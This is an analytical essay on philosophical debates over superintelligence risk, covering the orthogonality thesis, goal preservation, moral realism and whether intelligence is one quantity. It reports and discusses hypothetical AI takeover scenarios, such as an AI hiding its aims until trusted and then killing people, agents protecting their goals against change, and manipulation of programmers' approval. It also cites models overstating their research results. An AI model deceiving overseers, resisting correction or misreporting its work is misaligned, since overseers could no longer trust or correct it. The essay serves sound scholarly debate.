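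*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with AI 2027, a forecast that Scott Alexander helped to write. In its darker ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved the alignment problem, oversees cures for most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone because they are in its way. This AI hasn't misunderstood anybody, so Pinker can't answer the scenario by saying that a superintelligent system wouldn't be so foolish. He needs other arguments, such as his doubts that intelligence brings a desire for dominance or that engineers would be so careless. He also denies that intelligence is a single quantity, which Alexander (2026) criticizes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

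Bensinger argues that telling a machine to do what people mean helps only if the machine already wants to follow that instruction in the intended sense. Programmers have to create that desire while the machine is still too simple to understand what they are asking for, and before there is a superintelligence that could point out their mistakes. If the machine misunderstands them, it could grow into a superintelligence that understands what they meant but is indifferent to it, because it already wants something else.

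### Where the goal is kept

Loosemore did not accept that any of this answered him. In the forum discussion he said that his "doctrine" was only shorthand for what MIRI's writers had described. Their machine sees massive evidence that a plan defeats the point of its goal, and follows the literal wording anyway. He has some grounds for this, since two of the writers he quotes, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, had imagined a "Golem Genie" that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. That sounds more like a machine that doesn't understand the purpose of its instructions than one that understands it and doesn't care.

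His more interesting reply concerns how a machine represents its goal. In the design he attacks, the goal is a statement kept separate from the rest of the machine's knowledge, and the machine ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy it, so no amount of knowledge can correct the goal. Loosemore prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small components adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. He wants motives to work this way too. "Make people happy" would then be connected to everything the machine had learned about consent, fear and protest, and a plan to drug the whole population would conflict with thousands of constraints. In the forum discussion he suggests giving final goals no special status.

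Loosemore counts no human-level machines of the kind he attacks and about seven billion examples of the kind he favours, namely people. People are mixed evidence for his view. Very few pursue one aim to the exclusion of everything else, which supports his claim about monomania. But they include fraudsters and tyrants, some of whom understand their victims very well. And people who learn why they evolved a taste for sugar don't decide that they have misread their instructions and give up sweeteners. A mind full of weak constraints may be much less literal than the nanny, but it will protect people only if enough of those constraints favour them.

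Loosemore would also add code that makes the machine check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had called such a check "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't check with them first.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have different designs in mind. If the machine needs permission for every action, Loosemore is right, because it would also need permission to abduct a programmer. Yudkowsky is right if the machine instead tries to increase a measure of approval, since it could do that by altering the programmers' brains. Loosemore's design is clearly safer, but it still needs a definition of permission, and a machine that could talk the programmers into anything could always get their permission.

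Later in the discussion, Loosemore concedes that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely" would behave in the crazy way he criticises. He isn't worried, because he thinks such systems would behave erratically throughout their development and so would never become dangerous. This is a reasonable prediction about engineering, but it is a weaker claim than the one in his paper, that the scenarios contradict themselves.

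### What language models changed

When Loosemore wrote, nobody had built either of the machines he described at anything like human level. Today's language models look much more like the one he favoured. They contain vast numbers of interacting numerical values, most of which mean little on their own, and no line of code states the model's goals. The models also handle vague requests roughly as he and Pinker would have expected. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help ordering paperclips is likely to get a question about how many boxes they need.

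They also weaken Bensinger's point about timing. The programmers in his argument had to specify a goal before the machine could understand it, but a language model reads an enormous amount of human writing first, and developers shape its conduct afterwards. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a model therefore needs some grasp of concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early on. Developers can use this. Anthropic, for example, has had models criticise and revise their own answers using written principles, and has then trained them on the revisions. That is quite close to telling a machine to do what people mean, and nobody has to write out a full definition of honesty. The same essay accepts, alluding to the genie, that a model could know what honesty means and have no motive to be honest.

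People who fear superintelligence have also had to change their argument. MIRI still holds that superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals", but it now argues that training instils goals nobody chose, not that a machine would take its orders too literally. Critics can fairly call this a retreat from the Golem Genie, but it is less of a retreat from Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, in which a network had learned a category slightly different from the one its makers intended. CoinRun later produced a harmless case of much the same thing.

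Some people think the behavior of language models now also settles whether an AI that understands people's intentions would care about them. The models usually do what users intend, and it is hard to see what else caring would look like from the outside. This is real evidence that nobody had in 2014. But a system with other goals might behave the same way for as long as it depended on people's cooperation.

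Reward training also poses a difficulty for Loosemore's defenders. They say nobody would bother to build a machine whose goals are isolated from its knowledge, but reward training does something similar. A scoring system outside the model determines which answers are reinforced, and the model's understanding of what its developers want does not correct the score. If the scoring system gives flattery higher scores, training will make the model more flattering, even if the model can explain very well why flattery is bad for people.

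### The cure for cancer

In a 2019 book, Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds, or about nine million people a year. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has induced several kinds of tumour in every living person, because that is the fastest way to test them.

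In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports putting the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model available. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say what it would do. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It said no, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm".

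This result supports Pinker's side. The instruction mentioned only cancer and speed, but GPT-4o supplied the missing consideration, which Russell's machine never does. This shows that a fairly ordinary model can recognize that the plan is monstrous and explain why, and that a model doesn't automatically treat a badly worded instruction as its overriding goal.

But Thorstad gave GPT-4o the aim in a prompt, after OpenAI had trained it extensively to be a decent assistant, so he tested how a reasonably well-behaved system responds to a careless instruction. The harder worry is about a system that comes out of training with the wrong goal, and no prompt can put GPT-4o in that position. Thorstad's other probe has the same limitation. Researchers had trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. GPT-4o told Thorstad that this would be "inefficient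 and suboptimal", given that the game rewards opened chests. But GPT-4o was responding to a description of the game, and had not itself been trained into pursuing keys.

How much the refusal shows about a model's conduct depends on how likely other kinds of model would be to refuse too. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model that cares about people would refuse the tumour plan 99 times in 100, and one that doesn't understand the problem would refuse 5 times in 100. Someone who thought the two equally likely should, after a refusal, be about 95 per cent confident that the model cares. But suppose the alternative is an indifferent model that has learned which answers people approve of, and that it would refuse 95 times in 100. Someone who thought these two equally likely should, after a refusal, be only about 51 per cent confident that the model cares.

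The answer is some evidence of how the model would act, because a language model working as an agent acts by producing text. The network that refused the plan would also write the commands, so whatever produced the refusal might also affect its actions. But Thorstad described the monstrous plan himself and asked about it directly, which makes it about as easy to reject as it could be. An agent partway through a long project might meet a much less obvious harm that nobody had pointed out, while being rewarded for finishing quickly.

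Thorstad also argues from known cases of misplaced goals in AI systems. He accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, and notes that even slightly overvaluing people drinking green tea would count. A catastrophe needs something much worse, such as a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or that values some other goal enough to outweigh it. He argues that none of the known cases comes close, and that many involve very simple systems. He describes this evidence fairly, but as with the farm planner, a modest shortfall in how much a system cares can sometimes have a very large effect.

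## The reply that a superintelligence would question its own goals

People can reconsider a foolish goal and give it up, something Bensinger's genie never does. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence could do the same. They say the usual case for fearing it seems to work only because the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through the argument.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

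Müller and Cannon reduce the argument that superintelligent AI threatens human survival to two premises. The first, inspired by I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, is that superintelligent AI could realistically arrive and that people would not be able to control it. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that the charitable readings use different senses of "intelligence". People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because they imagine a mind like their own but more capable in every way, which is general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. Because the premises rely on different senses of the word, the conclusion does not follow from them.

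One obvious way to repair the argument is to point out that general intelligence includes instrumental skill. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of the mind. Similarly, a taxi driver can use driving skill to reach any destination, but the driver also has other abilities that affect where the taxi goes.

Müller and Cannon try giving "intelligence" one meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People reflect on their goals, especially when two goals conflict, and sometimes change them and act on the change. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain could not do the same. They assume only that intelligence has something to do with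 the ability to think about one's goals, not that clever beings are automatically good.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the claim that humans would lose control of a superintelligence looks doubtful. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, threatens nobody, and making it better at Go would not change that. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a more alarming chess computer, which works out that it would win more often with extra computing power and a secure electricity supply. It might even conclude that killing everyone was the safest way to win. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer becomes dangerous only when it considers what beyond the board affects its chances of winning.

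They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and lets the child win. They ask why a computer that can think of the power station would stop before asking whether winning at chess matters.

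Müller and Cannon's last illustration is an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". People who fear superintelligence expect AlphaGo+++ to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first two realisations but not the third.

They accept that a very capable instrumental system could cause great damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly, though they would not call it a superintelligence. This concession weakens their case more than they suggest. A system can be extremely good at breaking into computers without great breadth of view, and the damage would be the same whether or not it counted as a superintelligence.

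### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he says the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

Müller and Cannon listed four things a defender might say about a superintelligence: that it can't reflect on its goals, that it can but wouldn't, that it would never revise them, or that it would revise them and not act on the revision. Häggström rejects the claim that it can't reflect, since a superintelligence by definition outdoes people at reflection too. He also denies that it would ignore its revised goals, because in AI theory a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals. People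 do so more than other animals, but he admits that extending this trend to a superintelligence would be a wild extrapolation.

The reply depends on a superintelligence revising its goals. Like Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill, a machine that wants to maximise paperclips would judge any new goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by its present one, so it would stick to paperclips. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond its interest in paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up.

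He allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and can read its source code. The stronger AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maker would rewrite its goal, because that way there would be more paperclips.

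Häggström says that AlphaGo+++ can consider any thought a person can, but that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is a ball of green cheese. According to Müller and Cannon, the thoughts the machine is supposed to miss include that killing all humans has "negative utility". Häggström says that for this machine "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, so the thought is false. That reading is strained, since Müller and Cannon obviously weren't talking about Go. He does better later, when he imagines the machine agreeing that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, but replying that it cares about Go.

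This is a good answer to the half of the dilemma about instrumental skill. A planner looking for anything that might stop it winning will think of the electricity supply and the people who control it, and it can think about its own goal too. The machine can have any of these thoughts, but only some give it a reason to act, so Häggström doesn't need an arbitrary line between thoughts it can have and thoughts it can't.

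He only partly answers the point about general intelligence. He shows that a machine with one fixed final goal could reflect on that goal very intelligently and still keep it. But he assumes that the machine has such a goal, and he admits that this makes his reply to Lindenfors a little circular.

Human experience shows that a general intelligence *can* revise its goals, but Müller and Cannon would need to show more than that. The danger would be removed only if almost every superintelligence with a bad goal revised it in a way that was good for people. Many clever people don't revise their bad goals. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists some brilliant scientists who did evil things, among them Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate and ardent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's germ-warfare programme.

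### When an agent keeps its goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Its example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves and earns rewards between 0 and 1. The agent finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

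Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 if it keeps playing properly and 0 if it stops trying (the figures are made up). If it scores the future by the utility function it will have by then, it expects 1 from typing the command and 0.6 from not typing it, so it types the command. If it scores the future by its present function, it foresees that typing the command would make it stop trying and earn 0, so it leaves the bug alone. A third kind of agent doesn't foresee that a new function would change how it plays. It expects 0.6 either way, so it has no reason to avoid the command.

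Everitt and colleagues prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result about goal preservation. "Harmless" means that the original goal survives, which is good only if that goal was good. An agent that does rewrite its goal doesn't much help Müller and Cannon's argument either, because it has replaced chess with a goal it can't fail at, and its only remaining aim is to stop anyone from changing it back.

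Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it still has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it fails to pursue it. In one of their examples, slightly simplified by a critic in a forum discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. On the second day she paints nothing, but this isn't irrational because she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replies that she was irrational on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and knowingly did something that would prevent it.

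The critic seems right if wanting a blue wall means wanting the wall to end up blue. Southan says in the discussion that keeping a goal usually does help an agent achieve it, and that his argument is not a prediction about what agents will do. Even if he is right, a superintelligence might well keep its goal, but defenders could no longer say that rationality alone guarantees this. They would have to argue about which machines people are likely to build, as another participant does. He thinks people are likely to build AIs that judge the future by their own current values, because people are roughly like that themselves, current AIs seem to be a bit like that too, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't.

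Bostrom, who calls goal preservation "goal-content integrity", gives several exceptions himself. An agent might change its goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because storing part of the goal took more resources than that part was worth. It might also have a goal about its goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. This last case is the closest to what Müller and Cannon have in mind, but it requires an agent that already wants to be compassionate.

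### People, and machines with several aims

Humans don't fit this picture well. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to come to value their own child for its own sake. He suggests they may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent. Häggström thinks people change their aims partly because they are confused about what they want, and that single-mindedness need not be a sign of stupidity. His example of a nearly single-minded human is a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother.

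Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that a machine's final goal may instead be like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers override their need for food, but they still feel hungry, and they usually starve themselves for a cause they already believed in.

The problem with such explanations is that they can present any change of heart as the pursuit of some deeper aim. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) gives the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money. One could say that Scrooge had always wanted happiness and found a better way to get it. But "happiness" is so vague that this explains very little, and Petersen concludes that there is no sharp line between working out what one's final goal is and finding means to a vaguer one. If he is right, many people have no fixed final goal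 by which to judge a proposed change to their goals.

A superintelligent machine might not have a single goal. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect training to produce a mixture of impulses. If the machine gives these impulses fixed weights, such as three points for a paperclip and two for a tree, the argument for goal preservation still applies, with the total score as the goal. Without fixed weights, the machine has no single present goal by which to judge a change to its goals.

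Suppose a superintelligence wants knowledge, human approval and human welfare, and must decide how much each matters. If it stopped caring about welfare, it could gain knowledge by experimenting on people and approval by flattering them. If it curbed its curiosity instead, it might serve both approval and welfare better. Either change could make its goals more compatible, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously favour one over the other. Müller and Cannon's argument is therefore stronger for a machine with several competing goals, which might change them a great deal. But the goals it ends up with could depend on the mixture it started with.

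Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an agent's goal could be pictured as moving around in the space of possible goals until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle almost anywhere. But there might be only a few places where it can settle, like valleys in a landscape, and developers would then have to start the machine on a slope that led to a good one. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, thinks that a general AI may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world and itself. He does not find this reassuring, and asks how anyone could be confident that the new goal would include respect for human beings.

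### If there are moral truths

According to moral realism, some things are worth pursuing whatever anybody thinks. If that is right, a superintelligence that questions its goals ought to discover what those things are, as it discovers other truths, and pursue them. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

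Häggström calls the assumptions behind this argument the "Moral Realism Tall Order". They are that moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent mind can find them, and that finding them makes it act on them.

Anti-realists deny that there are any such truths. Müller and Cannon think a defender of the orthogonality thesis could take this position, but only by accepting that any goal is as good as any other and that people can't discuss which is better. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism himself yet says he discusses ethics almost every day. But Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of those who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

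Moral sceptics deny that anyone can know moral truths. Dung says they play only a minor role in current debates, but milder doubts are also possible. *Against Coercion* gives humans and AI only "a decent chance" of agreeing on moral values if realism is true, because it remains an open question how either would discover the truths. A physicist with a consistent but mistaken theory can test it by experiment, but it is much less clear what would correct a machine whose moral views had the same flaw.

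Internalists think moral judgements motivate by themselves, while externalists think a person can sincerely judge that something is wrong and not care. In the same survey, about 41 per cent of the specialists favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. If opinions on the two questions were independent, about 27 per cent (0.65 × 0.41) would accept both realism and internalism. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. A survey can't settle whether the argument is right, but these figures do suggest that nobody should rely on it.

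Many internalists also hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh them. A superintelligence might be neither normal nor rational in the required sense. Dung argues that even the strongest internalism offers no reassurance. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on ethics and be completely unmoved by them. Strong internalists allow that such a person could exist, but say that the professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence declared that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, they would conclude that it hadn't meant what it said.

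This seems to me to defeat the argument as long as internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement.

A critic could instead claim that any mind that fully understood what suffering is like would want to prevent it. This is a prediction about how minds work, so it would need evidence from minds quite unlike human ones.

### Petersen's superethical machine

Petersen tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that there are moral truths. He starts by asking whether a staple counts as a paperclip, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or a clip that nobody could ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. He argues that no programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was. Bostrom agrees that a machine would have to learn goals as complex as human values.

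The objection that a machine can't learn a final goal rests on what Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the machine can seek coherence, looking for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, and treating no part of the whole as beyond question.

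Petersen uses personal identity to connect coherence to ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines an agent who fails to do this. Her Hortense, based on Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays, knows that she will want to cancel her Tuesday operation when the day comes, so she might hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks Hortense is hardly a single agent.

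Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and another agent that carries on its goal. Bostrom suggests telling such agents apart by their goals, as "teleological threads", rather than by their bodies or memories. Petersen extends the thread back to the machine's designers. If they built it to make paperclips, they wanted paperclips that someone could use, and he argues that this helps determine the machine's goal. He also sees no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's, so the machine ends up looking for a goal that coheres with everyone's. Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

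The steps about sharp lines are the weakest. Paris is not a village, even though there is no sharp line between a village and a city. Similarly, a machine could care a great deal about its copies and very little about its designers, even if no sharp line separates the two. It is also unclear why coherence would commit the machine to its designers' aims. Children can know what their parents hoped for and choose another life without contradicting themselves. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering.

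He also recognises an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size, because a machine might not need to learn them. In that case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. Someone who would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent could then lower it to 7, assuming that an ethical superintelligence would never cause one.

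Language models make Petersen's starting point look more plausible than it did in 2016, since they learn what words like "paperclip" mean from how people use them. But the machine he describes works out its goal by reasoning, whereas reward training shapes a model from outside.

### A morality that does not favour people

Even a superintelligence that discovered the correct ethics and acted on it might not be good for humans. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might come to agree, perhaps without harming anybody. They don't advocate this view. Dung thinks that if extinction were morally good, people probably shouldn't resist it.

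Häggström takes a more detailed case from Bostrom's 2014 book. Suppose the correct ethics is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells everyone to bring about as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. Human brains are very inefficient at producing pleasure from a given amount of matter. A perfectly ethical machine would therefore turn as much matter as it could, including people, into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. The outcome for those people would be much the same as if the machine's goal were to make paperclips.

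Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, and hedonium gets the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies. But a machine that cared only about total pleasure would not agree to this, because the last galaxy would add as much pleasure as any other. People could have their preserve only if they could give the machine values other than the correct ones, which they could not do if the argument from moral realism is sound.

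## The reply that intelligence is not one quantity and cannot be cut off from values

Müller and Cannon accept that a mind could greatly exceed people in general intelligence, and argue about what it would do. Pinker doubts that "general intelligence" describes anything a machine could have more of. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. If he is right, people who fear a superintelligence are extrapolating a quantity that doesn't exist.

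### The sped-up Einstein

Steven Pinker argues that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published with a reply (*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, 2022). Pinker defines intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He expects engineers to build "better and better gadgets", and says that nobody who wants the best possible driver will care whether it can also babysit.

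Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, so he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If sped-up versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen joined it, and they all worked with thousands of copies of themselves, there would soon be little intellectual work left for the original humans.

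Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein thought, for example, that only a world government could save mankind, and Pinker didn't see why producing such advice in seconds would count as superintelligence. He also said that extra speed helps little when a search grows exponentially. If the number of possible theories doubles with each extra symbol, a machine that tries them blindly a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten symbols longer, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Aaronson objected that the machine in his example has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed, so it does not search blindly.

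Pinker's better point is that scientists have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten years, half thinking and half laboratory work. If the thinking goes a thousand times faster, it takes about two days, but the project still takes about five years, half the original time. If laboratory work is only one year of the ten, the project goes about ten times faster. This limits how fast a superintelligence could advance medicine, for example. But its human rivals have to wait for the same experiments, so it could still get well ahead of them.

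A month later the argument turned to *g*, the statistical factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g*, and asked why it couldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker replied in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, published by Aaronson, that *g* summarises differences among people but doesn't explain how minds work. He says that cars with powerful engines often have better sound systems, but nobody can design a supercar by extrapolating from that. He compares superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could define and would recognise on sight, although no advanced physiology called "superpower" exists.

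Aaronson took this as a concession. If people would recognise a superintelligence when they saw one, the idea makes sense, and the remaining question is whether anyone could build one. He saw no reason to think the human brain is near the physical limit of intelligence, since it has to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and it didn't evolve to do algebraic number theory.

Pinker answered with the example of the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s but which never arrived because it would have been hard to make and not very useful. In reply, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a single device for sending messages, playing music and managing money. The sceptic could rightly say that each of these would be very hard, but computers now do all three. Pinker's example is a fair warning about technological forecasts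 in general, but it has held up less well as a forecast about AI, because companies now sell single models that write code, translate and give advice, and people evidently want them.

### Alexander's answer

Pinker repeated the objection in his open letter of September 2026. In the passage Alexander quotes, he complains that doom scenarios extrapolate intelligence from animals through humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He adds that any real system has to learn about the world through observation and experiment.

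Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, which he thinks only a pedant would dispute. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and some later system to exceed people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but knows of no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability. He also points to Pinker's record. In 2022, Gary Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", but GPT-4 later answered the trophy question correctly.

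Alexander then argues that *g* is not unique to humans. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in the abilities of rats, and comparisons across primates and other animals suggest that some species are more capable in general than others. He says the same holds for successive AI models, where those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

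The comparison across generations of models is weaker evidence for a single underlying ability than it looks. Developers give each new model more computing power, more data and more varied training, so its scores would rise together even if the skills had little to do with each other. Similarly, a car from 2026 has better brakes, headlights and satellite navigation than one from 1986 because manufacturers improved all of them, not because the parts share some general quality. A better test would compare models of similar size and date, and check whether those that were unexpectedly good at one thing were also good at others.

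For Alexander's purposes, though, it may not matter why the scores rise together. Pinker himself says that horsepower is a meaningful variable even though it doesn't explain how cars move. Someone who wants to know which car will win a race can still use horsepower.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale either. Suppose one system scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for persuasion, and another scores 5 and 6. If the two skills count equally, the first system wins by 12 to 11, but if persuasion counts double, the second wins by 17 to 15. Pinker can fairly say that neither is simply more intelligent. But a third system that scores 10 and 8 beats both on any weighting. Bostrom's definition likewise compares a system with people domain by domain. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence isn't one quantity and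 that AI may run into bottlenecks. They reply that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree with Pinker that any overall score would be arbitrary, because there is no correct way to list and weight everything a mind might do. They also think a system that beats people at virtually everything is much less likely than one that is brilliant at many things and oddly bad at others. But they consider the odd failures weak evidence against general intelligence. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the broad abilities that tend to accompany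 such a score in people.

### Proofs, experiments and uneven ability

In 2022 Aaronson expected people to learn by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. By then, according to Alexander, an internal OpenAI model had also solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for more than a century the most famous open problem about prime numbers, followed in November. It would be hard to say that these machines only extrapolate text, if that means they are limited to what people already know.

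Yet Pinker's point about experiments applies least to mathematics, because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment. The research group Epoch AI tested something closer to ordinary science in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it by 3 points and 0.4 points. The models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

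The comparison is a little harsh on the models, since Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and many human researchers with the same budget would presumably have missed it too. But it fits what Heylighen had written in August. He expected extra computing power to help greatly with proofs, coding and chess, but much less with societies, markets or the weather, where reliable information is lacking. He cites an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did much worse than people on open-ended research questions. In his own example, a system with good statistics could find patterns in where burglaries happen, but no system could predict who will commit which burglary and when, because nobody has the data.

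So current AI ability is uneven, roughly as Pinker's view would suggest, but it is also improving very broadly, as Alexander says. How dangerous this is depends on the answer to a question that Robbins (2026), writing in the novelist's voice in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, puts to Alexander: "Smarter at what?" A machine that could prove any theorem but couldn't deceive a bank clerk would not be much of a threat. Suppose a plan to seize power has four steps, and a system has a 90 per cent chance of managing each of the first three but only a 10 per cent chance of managing the last. If the steps are independent, the plan works about 7 per cent of the time. But if the system can pay people to do the last step, and they succeed 80 per cent of the time, the plan works about 58 per cent of the time. People constantly get round their own weaknesses in this way, for example by hiring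 plumbers.

The weakness in the Epoch AI result matters more than most would, because Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines being better than people at designing machines. If AI remains poor at inventing training methods, the explosion will be slow to start, even if AI proves many theorems. Heylighen doubts that the explosion would go far in any case, because a machine learns nothing new about the outside world by rewriting its own code. That seems right, but better training methods could let a machine learn more from each observation.

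Uneven ability could also make the danger harder to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that superintelligence may surprise people who expect AI to become humanlike first. A system that still made ridiculous mistakes about strawberries could seem harmless long after it had become very good at breaking into computers.

### Values and the frame problem

In the 2022 exchange, Pinker wrote, alluding to Hume, that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and that someone has to build it into a system. This is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, and it puts Pinker closer to Bostrom on this point than to most of Bostrom's critics. Heylighen rejects the thesis because he thinks a mind cannot be intelligent in the real world without values by which to judge what is relevant.

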